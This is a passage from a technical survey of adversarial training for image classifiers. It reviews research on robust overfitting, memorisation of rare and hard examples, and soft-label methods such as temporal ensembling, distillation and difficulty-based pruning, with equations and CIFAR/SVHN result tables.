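Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Let J be the adversarial loss, meaning the highest loss L within the budget ε around a natural example x. Their theorem assumes that moving an input by a distance r changes the gradient of L with respect to the weights by at most Kr, for some constant K. Then for any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

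$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_2)\|_2\;\le\;\|\nabla_\theta L(x,y,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(x,y,\theta_2)\|_2+2\varepsilon K$$

At each of θ₁ and θ₂, the worst-case input lies within ε of x, so its gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most εK. Adding these two differences to the change in the gradient at x from θ₁ to θ₂ gives the bound.

When θ₁ and θ₂ are almost identical, the gradient at x barely changes, but 2εK does not approach zero. A tiny weight update can change which perturbation is worst, and the training gradient may then jump. The theorem allows such jumps but does not prove that they happen, so Dong and colleagues tested for them. When they moved the weights slightly in a random direction, the gradient of PGD training changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and the natural loss changed more smoothly.

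PGD training probably works with true labels despite this instability because images of the same class push the weights in similar directions. With random labels, there is no such common direction. PGD training also failed when 80% of the labels were random, and Dong and colleagues suggest that unstable gradients from the wrongly labelled images overwhelmed the useful gradients from the correctly labelled ones.

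Early in TRADES training, the loss term for natural examples has a much larger gradient than the term for perturbed ones, so the network starts by memorising the natural images. During the first 25 epochs, clean training accuracy began to rise while robust training accuracy did not.

To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues added a natural loss to PGD training:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(x,y,\theta)+\gamma\,J(x,y,\theta)$$

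They raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, and training on random labels now converged. Applying the theorem to this mixture replaces 2εK with 2γεK, so the possible jumps are small at first and grow only after the network has begun to fit the natural images. Once γ reaches 1, the loss is exactly that of ordinary PGD training. The network therefore had enough capacity, and training had originally failed because of optimisation.

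That capacity has limits, as neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy with a perturbation budget of 32/255, even with true labels. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation when perturbations are very small, but needs more as they grow.

Dong and colleagues conclude that common regularisers do not significantly affect memorisation, but their results are less clear-cut. With both data augmentation and weight decay, robust training accuracy on random labels fell from 99.55% to 69.62%, while clean training accuracy stayed above 99%. Robust memorisation may therefore be easier to limit than memorisation of natural images, although augmentation also gives the network more versions of each image to fit.

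These results do not show how much networks memorise when the labels are true. Robust training accuracy was almost the same with true and random labels, so high robust training accuracy is not evidence of memorisation in the leave-one-out sense. The four measures of network complexity that Dong and colleagues tried do not show it either. Three of them did not reliably predict the gap between robust training and test accuracy, and by some measures networks trained on random labels were simpler than networks trained on true ones. Their further claim that memorised one-hot labels cause robust overfitting therefore needs separate evidence.

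### Why memorising rare examples can improve clean accuracy

Feldman introduced his score as part of an argument that accurate classifiers may have to memorise. An image class contains many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and many of these are rare. In a training set of n images, some subpopulations will appear only once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, memorising the label of its one example will probably help the classifier label later images of the same kind, but if it is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A learner cannot tell from a single example which case applies, so to benefit from the useful examples it must memorise the useless ones too.

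Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so:

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[m_1],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here err(A) is the algorithm's expected error on new data, opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve, and m₁ is the number of once-seen training examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once among n examples.

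Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear once, and each of these that the classifier gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to the error. A classifier that guessed their labels among ten equally common classes would get 90% of them wrong, which would add 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15%.

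The argument also applies to noisy data, as long as the label given to an example seen only once is still more likely to be correct than any other label. It does not justify memorising a wrong label in a common subpopulation, where the correct label can be learned from the other examples.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on ImageNet, where about 32% of training examples had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a test image of the same class. These pairs involved 2.92% of the test images, most of which depended on just one training image. This is direct evidence that memorisation helps, although the benefit is modest. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization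 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that theoretical settings in which memorisation is necessary may not resemble typical datasets.

### Whether memorisation also helps robust accuracy

In Feldman's model, memorising an example helps only to the extent that the network's prediction on it carries over to other members of its subpopulation. Memorisation would improve robust accuracy only if resistance to attack carried over as well.

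Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-100. They called a training example atypical if its memorisation score under natural training exceeded 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. They called a test image atypical if its correct classification depended strongly on one of these training examples. During PGD training, a ResNet-18 reached almost 100% clean accuracy and about 80% robust accuracy on the atypical training examples. On the atypical test images, clean accuracy gradually rose to about 40%, as Feldman's theory would predict, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%. Xu and colleagues suggest that robustness needs more data than clean accuracy does, and that a rare subpopulation provides only one or a few images.

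Memorisation might also do harm. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved that fitting wrong labels can destroy robustness even when clean accuracy stays high. Suppose the data lie in a limited number of balls of radius ρ, each containing a single true class. If the training set is large enough, each ball will probably contain at least one mislabelled example. A classifier that fits every training label is wrong at that example, which lies within 2ρ of every other point in the ball. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can therefore cause an error from any point in the ball by moving it to the mislabelled example.

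With ten equally likely balls covering all the data and 1% of labels flipped, about 5,300 training examples are enough to put a mislabelled example in every ball with 95% probability. Any classifier that memorises those labels then has an adversarial error of 100%. The theorem applies only if the attacker's budget is about as large as the clusters in the data, and Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. On MNIST's handwritten digits, however, they found that adversarial error rose sharply as they added label noise, while natural error grew much more slowly.

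In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that under moderate perturbations, adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible clean and robust error. This more favourable result is compatible with the earlier theorem because the two make different assumptions about the data and the perturbations. Together they imply that memorising wrong labels does not always harm robustness.

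Sanyal and colleagues also argue that adversarial training avoids some memorisation. When they randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, natural training fitted the whole training set, while adversarial training left 997 examples misclassified, 994 of which had randomised labels. However, 15% of MNIST is about 9,000 images, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the randomised labels. On CIFAR-10, the training images that only the adversarially trained network misclassified tended to have high memorisation scores. Avoiding memorisation could explain part of the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training, because a network that doesn't fit rare examples loses the benefit Feldman describes.

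How many training examples adversarial training fails to fit depends on the setting. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a wide network reached 99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training set, including the atypical examples. To test how fitting atypical examples affects accuracy on other images, they trained networks on all the typical examples (scores below 0.02) plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without atypical examples had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Adding all the atypical examples lowered these figures to 85% and 44%, even though it made the training set larger. Adding them did no such harm in natural training.

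Xu and colleagues propose that the damage comes from atypical images that resemble another class. For example, a network that memorises a plate that looks like an apple may then confuse ordinary apples with plates. Their test set contains typical images, so it leaves out the images that atypical training examples help most. The experiment therefore measures the harm from memorisation but not its overall effect.

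A comparison of two checkpoints from ordinary PGD training on the full dataset gives a fuller picture. Robust accuracy here is under PGD.

| CIFAR-100 test images | Clean, best robust checkpoint | Clean, best clean checkpoint | Robust, best robust checkpoint | Robust, best clean checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.4% | 21.9% |
| Typical | 90.6% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% | 40.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

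By the time clean accuracy peaked, late in training, the network had gained more than 10 points of clean accuracy on atypical images and lost 8 points of robust accuracy on typical ones. Robust accuracy on atypical images was low at both checkpoints, so it contributed nothing to the decline. But memorising atypical examples cannot be the whole cause, because accuracy on typical images still fell slightly late in training when Xu and colleagues removed every atypical example.

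Their method, Benign Adversarial Training, is designed to keep the useful part of memorisation. It gives less weight to atypical examples that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class, and adds a loss that keeps typical examples of different classes apart in the network's internal representation. On a ResNet-18, it mainly improved clean accuracy, which was 59.5%, compared with 56.9% for the best robust checkpoint of PGD training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.3%, compared with 23.6%. On a wider network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.5% to 24.8%, but the published results for the baseline's best robust and best clean checkpoints are identical, so the baseline may not have been properly early-stopped.

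## Memorised one-hot labels and softer training targets

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the memorisation of one-hot labels. Training on a one-hot label pushes the model towards complete confidence in the true class, and adversarial training does this for every perturbed version of the image that the attacker can reach. If complete confidence is unreasonable for some images, a softer target, which leaves some probability for other classes, should reduce robust overfitting.

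### The argument and its evidence

The argument's first premise is that some training images naturally lie close to a decision boundary, such as a blurred photograph of a cat that could pass for a dog. The second is that a network should have low confidence when it classifies perturbed versions of such an image, so the one-hot label assigns too much probability to one class. Dong and colleagues call these labels noisy, meaning that they don't suit the perturbed images even if they are correct for the originals. The third premise is that the network fits these labels late in training, after it has learned the easier examples, and that fitting them lowers robustness on new images.

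The first of two observations supporting the argument is that robust overfitting disappeared under both PGD training and TRADES when Dong and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget. The second premise predicts this, because a small perturbation leaves most images clearly in their own class. However, a smaller budget also makes the task easier. As the budget approaches zero, adversarial training approaches ordinary training, where test accuracy rarely declines. Any explanation in which the harm grows with perturbation size therefore predicts the same result.

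For the second observation, they trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their adversarial loss in each. The Kendall coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, so, ignoring ties, the networks agreed on which image was harder in about 92% of pairs. The coefficient was 0.78 between a wide residual network and a ResNet-18, which corresponds to agreement on 89% of pairs.

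Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the data and little on the particular training run. But an image can be hard because it is rare, and a confident label may be appropriate for a rare image. Dong and colleagues displayed some of the hardest images, which are difficult to recognise and may have wrong labels. Wrong labels could harm robustness even if no correctly labelled image has too confident a label, so these images don't help to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of overconfident ones.

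Neither observation tests the third premise. The closest support comes from Sanyal and colleagues, who found that early stopping kept a network from memorising wrong labels and also made it less vulnerable to attack.

Lee and Chung tested the role of the label more directly. They suspected that robust overfitting comes from "unlearnable" training images, which the network can fit only by memorising noise patterns. They shuffled the labels of only these images. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy declined just as it had with the correct labels.

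Random labels didn't make the decline worse, which suggests that fitting these images causes the harm regardless of how well the labels suit them. Softer targets could still help, because they don't require the network to reach full confidence and so reduce the need to memorise an image.

### Temporal ensembling

Many methods for learning from noisy labels discard suspect examples. Dong and colleagues wanted to keep every example because robustness requires a lot of data, so they adapted temporal ensembling, a method from semi-supervised learning that discourages a network's predictions from changing quickly from its past ones.

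The method stores a running prediction for each training example, with one probability per class, and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)\,f(x_i)$$

Here f(x_i) is the network's current output on the natural example. Dong and colleagues set η to 0.9, so each new prediction contributes a tenth. The method then rescales the running prediction to sum to 1, which gives p̂_i, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

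$$L\big(f(x_i'),\,y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f(x_i')-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy with the one-hot label, computed on the adversarial example x′_i. The second term grows as the network's output on that adversarial example moves away from the running prediction. The weight w rises gradually to 30. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) reports that the penalty takes effect close to the first drop in learning rate, about when robust overfitting begins.

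Suppose an ambiguous image belongs to the first of three classes and has a running prediction of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). In the current epoch, the network outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) on the natural image. The first entry of the running prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52, and the whole vector becomes (0.520, 0.385, 0.095).

Now suppose the network has started to memorise the image, and its output on the adversarial version is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The cross-entropy is only 0.11, but the squared distance from the running prediction is 0.243, which gives a penalty of 7.29 after multiplying by 30. If the output had matched the running prediction, the cross-entropy would have been 0.65 and the penalty zero. The total loss is lowest when the true-class probability is about 0.54, so it increases if the network becomes much more confident than it has been on average.

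For an easy image, however, the running prediction is already close to the one-hot label by the time the penalty takes effect, so the two loss terms hardly conflict.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding temporal ensembling to PGD training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last. Clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 82.35% at the best checkpoint and from 84.82% to 82.79% at the last. These figures are from single runs, with the best checkpoint chosen on the test set under a 10-step PGD attack. Over three runs, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.37% at the best checkpoint and 49.36% at the last with temporal ensembling, compared with 47.85% and 41.62% without it. Early stopping alone cannot provide the gain of about 2.5 points at the best checkpoint.

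Temporal ensembling does not always lower clean accuracy. With TRADES, it raised the three-run average of clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 81.34% to 83.66%, although AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 48.86% to 49.40%. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, the method reduced the decline in accuracy under 10-step PGD from 6.31 points to 2.67 but did not remove it.

Hameed and Buesser repeated the comparison with five runs per method. Their CIFAR-10 results closely match the originals, with 49.99% at the best checkpoint and 48.95% at the last, but their SVHN results do not match.

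| SVHN, AutoAttack accuracy | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | With temporal ensembling, best | With temporal ensembling, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 46.61% | 38.24% | 51.44% | 50.61% |
| Hameed and Buesser | 45.59% | 39.97% | 45.81% | 39.65% |

Hameed and Buesser attribute their failure to timing. Their networks fitted the SVHN training images with high confidence very early, before the penalty took effect. The running predictions were already close to one-hot by then, so penalising departures from them could not prevent memorisation. Dong and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually on SVHN, and a difference in when the penalty started could explain the disagreement. Temporal ensembling trains the network to match its own earlier predictions, so it works only if those predictions were appropriately uncertain for part of training.

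Hameed and Buesser also found that on CIFAR-10, when the penalty took effect at about epoch 90, the average true-class probability started to fall among examples with a loss below 0.5, which the network already fitted well. Dong and colleagues had intended the penalty for hard examples, but this result means that its success is also compatible with the opposing view that small-loss examples are to blame.

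### Label smoothing, self-adaptive training, distillation and co-teaching

Dong and colleagues compared temporal ensembling with four other methods, again on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Method | Clean, best | Clean, last | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.75% | 84.82% | 52.64% | 44.92% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 82.68% | 85.16% | 53.70% | 48.90% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
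| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 81.86% | 53.81% | 53.31% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84% | 85.26% | 54.89% | 53.80% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 82.22% | 51.27% | 50.52% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 82.79% | 55.79% | 54.83% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Uniform label smoothing mixes each one-hot label with an even distribution over all K classes. *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formula:

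$$y^{\mathrm{LS}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. The target is equally soft for clear and ambiguous images, and it doesn't reflect which other class an ambiguous image resembles. In the comparison, smoothing raised the AutoAttack peak by 1.3 points but left a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 5.9 for plain PGD training. An obvious refinement is to smooth each label in proportion to the example's difficulty.

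Self-adaptive training, which Huang, Zhang and Zhang proposed in 2020, starts with the one-hot label as the target and moves it a little towards the network's prediction each epoch. With a momentum of 0.9, a target of (1, 0, 0) and a prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would give a new target of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). If the network's predictions for an image stay spread across several classes, the target gradually spreads across them too. Temporal ensembling instead keeps the one-hot label in the loss throughout training. Self-adaptive training had the smallest gap under AutoAttack, at about half a point, but also the lowest clean accuracy at the last checkpoint.

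In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from the output of a teacher network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with averaging the student's weights over training. They used two teachers with the same architecture as the student, one trained adversarially and one naturally.

Distillation softens a teacher's output by dividing its logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a teacher misclassifies an image, with a logit of 2 for the true class, 4 for a wrong class and 0 for a third. Without softening, it assigns the true class a probability of 0.12 and the wrong class 0.87. With T = 2, these become 0.24 and 0.67. Averaging this softened output with the one-hot label gives a target of 0.62 for the true class and 0.33 for the wrong one.

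Weight averaging smooths the network rather than the labels. A common version, which *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describes, updates an average θ′ of the weights θ at every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The same work shows that averaging the weights improves robustness but doesn't prevent robust overfitting, since the average deteriorates after the learning rate changes. With τ = 0.999, an old set of weights loses half its influence in about 690 steps, or less than two epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. The average therefore soon follows the overfitted weights.

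Chen and colleagues report that the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets. They also tested their networks on adversarial examples made for other networks, to check that the gain did not come from uninformative gradients. Since the method changes both the targets and the weights, these gains alone do not show that softer labels prevent the decline.

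Co-teaching trains two networks at once without softening the labels. Each network picks the lowest-loss examples for the other to learn from, on the assumption that wrong labels tend to produce high losses. Dong and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the loss of training data, but whether it does worse than plain PGD training depends on the attack. Its best checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower under 10-step PGD but 1.9 points higher under AutoAttack. Setting aside high-loss examples thus improved robustness under AutoAttack, though using two networks may have contributed.

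Dong and colleagues conclude that temporal ensembling is more robust than the alternatives. This holds for every PGD result in the table, but the leading methods score almost the same under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint, temporal ensembling leads distillation with weight averaging by 0.17 points, less than the standard deviation across its own runs. At the last checkpoint, it is slightly behind both that method and self-adaptive training. Distillation with weight averaging also has about 2.5 points more clean accuracy, which makes it the better overall result here, although it requires training two teachers first.

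### Label noise from inherited labels

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) expressed the idea of unsuitable labels mathematically. They assume that every input has a true label distribution, so an ambiguous image might be a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. An attack changes the input and therefore its distribution, but the perturbed image keeps the original label. The mismatch between this label and the new distribution is label noise.

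They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of classes. Averaged over the training set, this distance is a lower limit on the fraction of wrong labels, apart from a sampling error. For an attack that takes one gradient step against a perfect classifier, they prove, with probability 1 − δ:

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{\Lambda}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

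Here p_e is the fraction of wrong labels among N training examples, and ε is the perturbation budget. The quantity q, called data quality, is the average probability of the given label under the true distribution for natural images. Λ limits how fast the true-class probability changes with the input, and σ_m and σ_M are lower and upper limits on its curvature.

For small budgets, the guaranteed noise grows with the budget and shrinks as data quality improves. If every natural image is unambiguous, q equals 1, the first term vanishes and the theorem no longer guarantees any noise. This guarantee therefore depends on ambiguous images, much like the one-hot-label argument. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the true-class probability for images curves upwards in every direction throughout the budget. More fundamentally, people would normally give a slightly perturbed image the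 same label as the original, so it is debatable whether the true distribution changes much.

Dong, Liu and Shang give the example of an attack that reduces the probability of the original class from 1 to 0.9, so that an inherited label is wrong with probability 0.1. Because the attack perturbs every training image, the effect is equivalent on their measure to at least 10% wrong labels. The comparison is limited because the original class is still the most probable one for every image. Each inherited label is too confident in the image's original class, whereas ordinary wrong labels assign images to different classes.

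To separate the perturbation from the rest of adversarial training, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on the fixed perturbed images in the ordinary way. When the perturbations were large, such as 16/255, its test error fell and then rose. The rise did not occur with the original images or with Gaussian noise, even at a radius of 80/255, chosen to make the test error comparable. Overfitting therefore doesn't require a new attack at every step, and input noise alone doesn't cause it. But adversarial perturbations differ from random ones in more than their effect on the true label, so the experiment cannot confirm that labels are the cause.

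They also trained a fairly large network for much longer than usual, with a fixed learning rate. Its robust test error rose, then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. Researchers had seen this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, in natural training with many wrong labels, which makes the comparison with label noise more plausible.

As a remedy, Dong, Liu and Shang use the predictions of a previously trained robust network as targets:

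$$\lambda\,f_{\hat\theta}(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

This is distillation from a robust teacher, where T is the temperature and λ is the weight given to the teacher. Chen and colleagues used T = 2 and λ = 0.5. Dong, Liu and Shang chose the values that gave the best predictions of the labels of perturbed validation images. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, without weight averaging or a naturally trained teacher.

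| Target | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 82.67% | 84.91% | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Teacher, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 82.89% | 85.49% | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| Teacher, T = 1.47, λ = 0.8 (automatic) | 84.26% | 84.47% | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

Changing the target alone removed nearly all of the decline, and clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by 1.6 points. The automatic settings also reduced the gap to 0.12 points on CIFAR-100. These results are stronger evidence for the role of targets than those from the combined method of Chen and colleagues. The combined method was also sensitive to its averaging settings. Its CIFAR-10 gap was 0.09 points in its original form, but about 1 point with a moving average and τ = 0.999.

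The automatic settings also change what the network learns from hard examples. For the misclassified image described earlier, with logits of 2, 4 and 0, they give a target of 0.36 for the true class and 0.60 for the class the network wrongly predicts. A network that matched this target would still misclassify the image. Part of the benefit may therefore come from no longer training the network to classify the hardest examples correctly, which would fit both Lee and Chung's results and the label-noise account.

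Dong, Liu and Shang acknowledge that one temperature and one mixing ratio for the whole training set cannot correct each example's label accurately. The method also needs a second training run to produce the teacher. With TRADES, the method raised peak accuracy under AutoAttack only from 48.50% to 48.75%, possibly because TRADES already uses the network's own prediction as a soft target for perturbed inputs.

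### Later soft-target methods

Training on soft targets can change the size of a network's logits, which can mislead gradient attacks. Defensive distillation, an older method that trained on softened outputs, often produced uninformative gradients. *LTD* (2021) aims to avoid this by using a relatively low temperature for the teacher and keeping the student's temperature the same during training and use.

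Other work produces the soft labels differently. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) derives them through self-distillation, and *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines labels under the network's own guidance, explicitly to reduce excessive memorisation. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts how soft the labels are for each class to make robustness more even across classes, since a network can be much easier to fool on some classes than on others.

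*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers a different explanation for why soft labels help. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and lorries. These features support robust classification, but they also raise the predicted probability of the other classes that share them, and a one-hot label penalises this. Late in training, the network relies less on shared features and more on those specific to one class. It also memorises training examples, and robust overfitting follows. A soft label that assigns some probability to "lorry" for a picture of a car reduces the pressure to discard the features they share.

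On this explanation, a soft target needs to identify the classes that an image resembles as well as lower the confidence. The comparison by Dong and colleagues fits this. Uniform smoothing, which treats all wrong classes alike, left most of the decline, while the three methods that use a network's own predictions reduced it to a point or less. However, those methods also adapt the amount of softening to each example, so the comparison doesn't show which property matters.

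## Hard examples: pruning them or smoothing their labels

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them, and that this makes the model less robust on new images. They tried removing hard examples from the training set (pruning) and smoothing each label in proportion to the example's difficulty, whereas uniform label smoothing treats easy and hard images alike. They submitted the paper in December 2022 and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in February 2025, so the methods they compare are mostly from 2022 or earlier.

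### Scoring difficulty

The difficulty score counts how often the network gets a training image wrong while it is learning. In each epoch, an example has a 0-1 loss of 0 if the network classifies it correctly and 1 if it does not. The score is the average over the first T epochs:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_t(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

Here ŷₜ is the class the network predicts in epoch t. Lee and colleagues usually set T to 90, ten epochs before the first drop in learning rate. An image the network misclassifies in 63 of the 90 epochs has a score of 0.7. The "hard" images are the 5,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, depending on the experiment.

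The network trains on adversarial examples, but the score uses natural ones because the adversarial version of an image changes with the training method and the epoch. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead rank images by their adversarial loss, averaged over the whole training run. A difficulty of 0.9 means that an image has a higher average loss than about 90% of the training set.

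Adversarial training widens the difference between easy and hard examples. Suppose a logistic classifier correctly classifies two examples, at distances of 1 and 4 from its decision boundary. It gives the wrong class a probability of 0.27 for the nearer example and 0.02 for the farther one, and the loss gradient is roughly proportional to this probability. An attack that moves both examples towards the boundary by 1 raises the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues prove that the difference always grows if the attack is not too large and all inputs have about the same length. In their neural networks, the average error on the 10,000 hardest images also grew with the perturbation budget, while the error on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed.

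### Pruning hard and easy examples

During PGD training, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise after the first drop in learning rate, just as robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest training images stayed the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty and found a similar pattern. The loss on the easiest group fell first, and the loss on the hardest groups fell mainly late in training, when robust test error was rising.

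This timing suggests that hard examples cause the damage, and pruning them is a more direct test of that idea. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 with and without 10,000 of the images.

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

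Removing the easiest fifth of the training images reduced robustness, as removing that much data normally would. Removing the hardest fifth raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The drop in clean accuracy is consistent with Feldman's argument that classifiers benefit from memorising rare examples.

The robust accuracies come from adaptive auto attack, or A³, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. A³ is a gradient attack with several restarts. It records which starting directions led to successful attacks in the first round and uses them to choose later starting points. It also stops attacking the images with the lowest losses, which are the least likely to end up misclassified, and spends the remaining steps on the others. On nearly 50 published defences, A³ always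 gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes. Scores under the two attacks are therefore not directly comparable, although the difference is usually small. Lee and colleagues name AutoAttack as their main test in one passage of their appendix, but their tables give A³.

The benefit of pruning depends on how much data is removed and on the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose as they pruned up to about 20% of the training set, then declined as they pruned more. With a budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, pruning the hardest 10% of examples lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%.

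Much of the decline also remained after pruning. Training without the 5,000 hardest images for all 200 epochs raised robust accuracy at the final checkpoint from 46.07% to 48.81%. This is still about 3 points below the 51.80% in the table, which comes from a better checkpoint of a network trained on all the images.

Part of the gain from pruning may come from changing the balance of classes. Hard images are concentrated in five of CIFAR-10's ten classes: birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. With TRADES, removing the 5,000 hardest images regardless of class raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%. Removing the 500 hardest from each class raised it only to 54.22%, and class-balanced pruning with three other difficulty scores gave no improvement.

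Class balance may help explain the disagreement with Liu, Huang and colleagues, who balanced the classes in their subsets. They started with the 10,000 easiest images and added progressively harder ones, up to the full training set. They found that the harder images still improved robustness as long as training stopped early. The two groups also used different networks and difficulty scores, which could also have contributed to the disagreement.

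### Tests of memorisation

Lee and colleagues tested whether the network memorises hard examples by training one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacking both networks on those images. The network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, while the other had 0%. On the 5,000 easiest images, a network trained without them still had substantial robust accuracy.

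This is Feldman's leave-one-out comparison applied to a whole group of images under attack, and it is good evidence that networks memorise the hard group. However, the 0% is less surprising given how the images were chosen. The network often misclassified them without any attack, even while training on them, so a network trained without them was unlikely to classify them correctly under attack. Removing the whole group also removes any hard images that might have helped the network classify the others.

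In another test, Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. They measured each network's robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget used in training.

| Training budget | Easiest: clean | Easiest: robust | Hardest: clean | Hardest: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
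| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

With natural training, models learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest, which would be very unlikely if most of the hard images had wrong labels. Adversarial training on the hardest images with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. Liu, Huang and colleagues also got near-trivial results from their hardest 10,000 images, and neither longer training nor other optimisers helped. At 2/255, though, robust accuracy was more than twice the guessing rate, so the hard images do contain information that survives small perturbations, and their usefulness for robustness depends on the budget.

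Finally, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. The table shows the results at the final checkpoint of PGD training.

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Random labels reduced clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4. This agrees with Lee and Chung's finding that shuffling the labels of unlearnable images did not worsen the decline.

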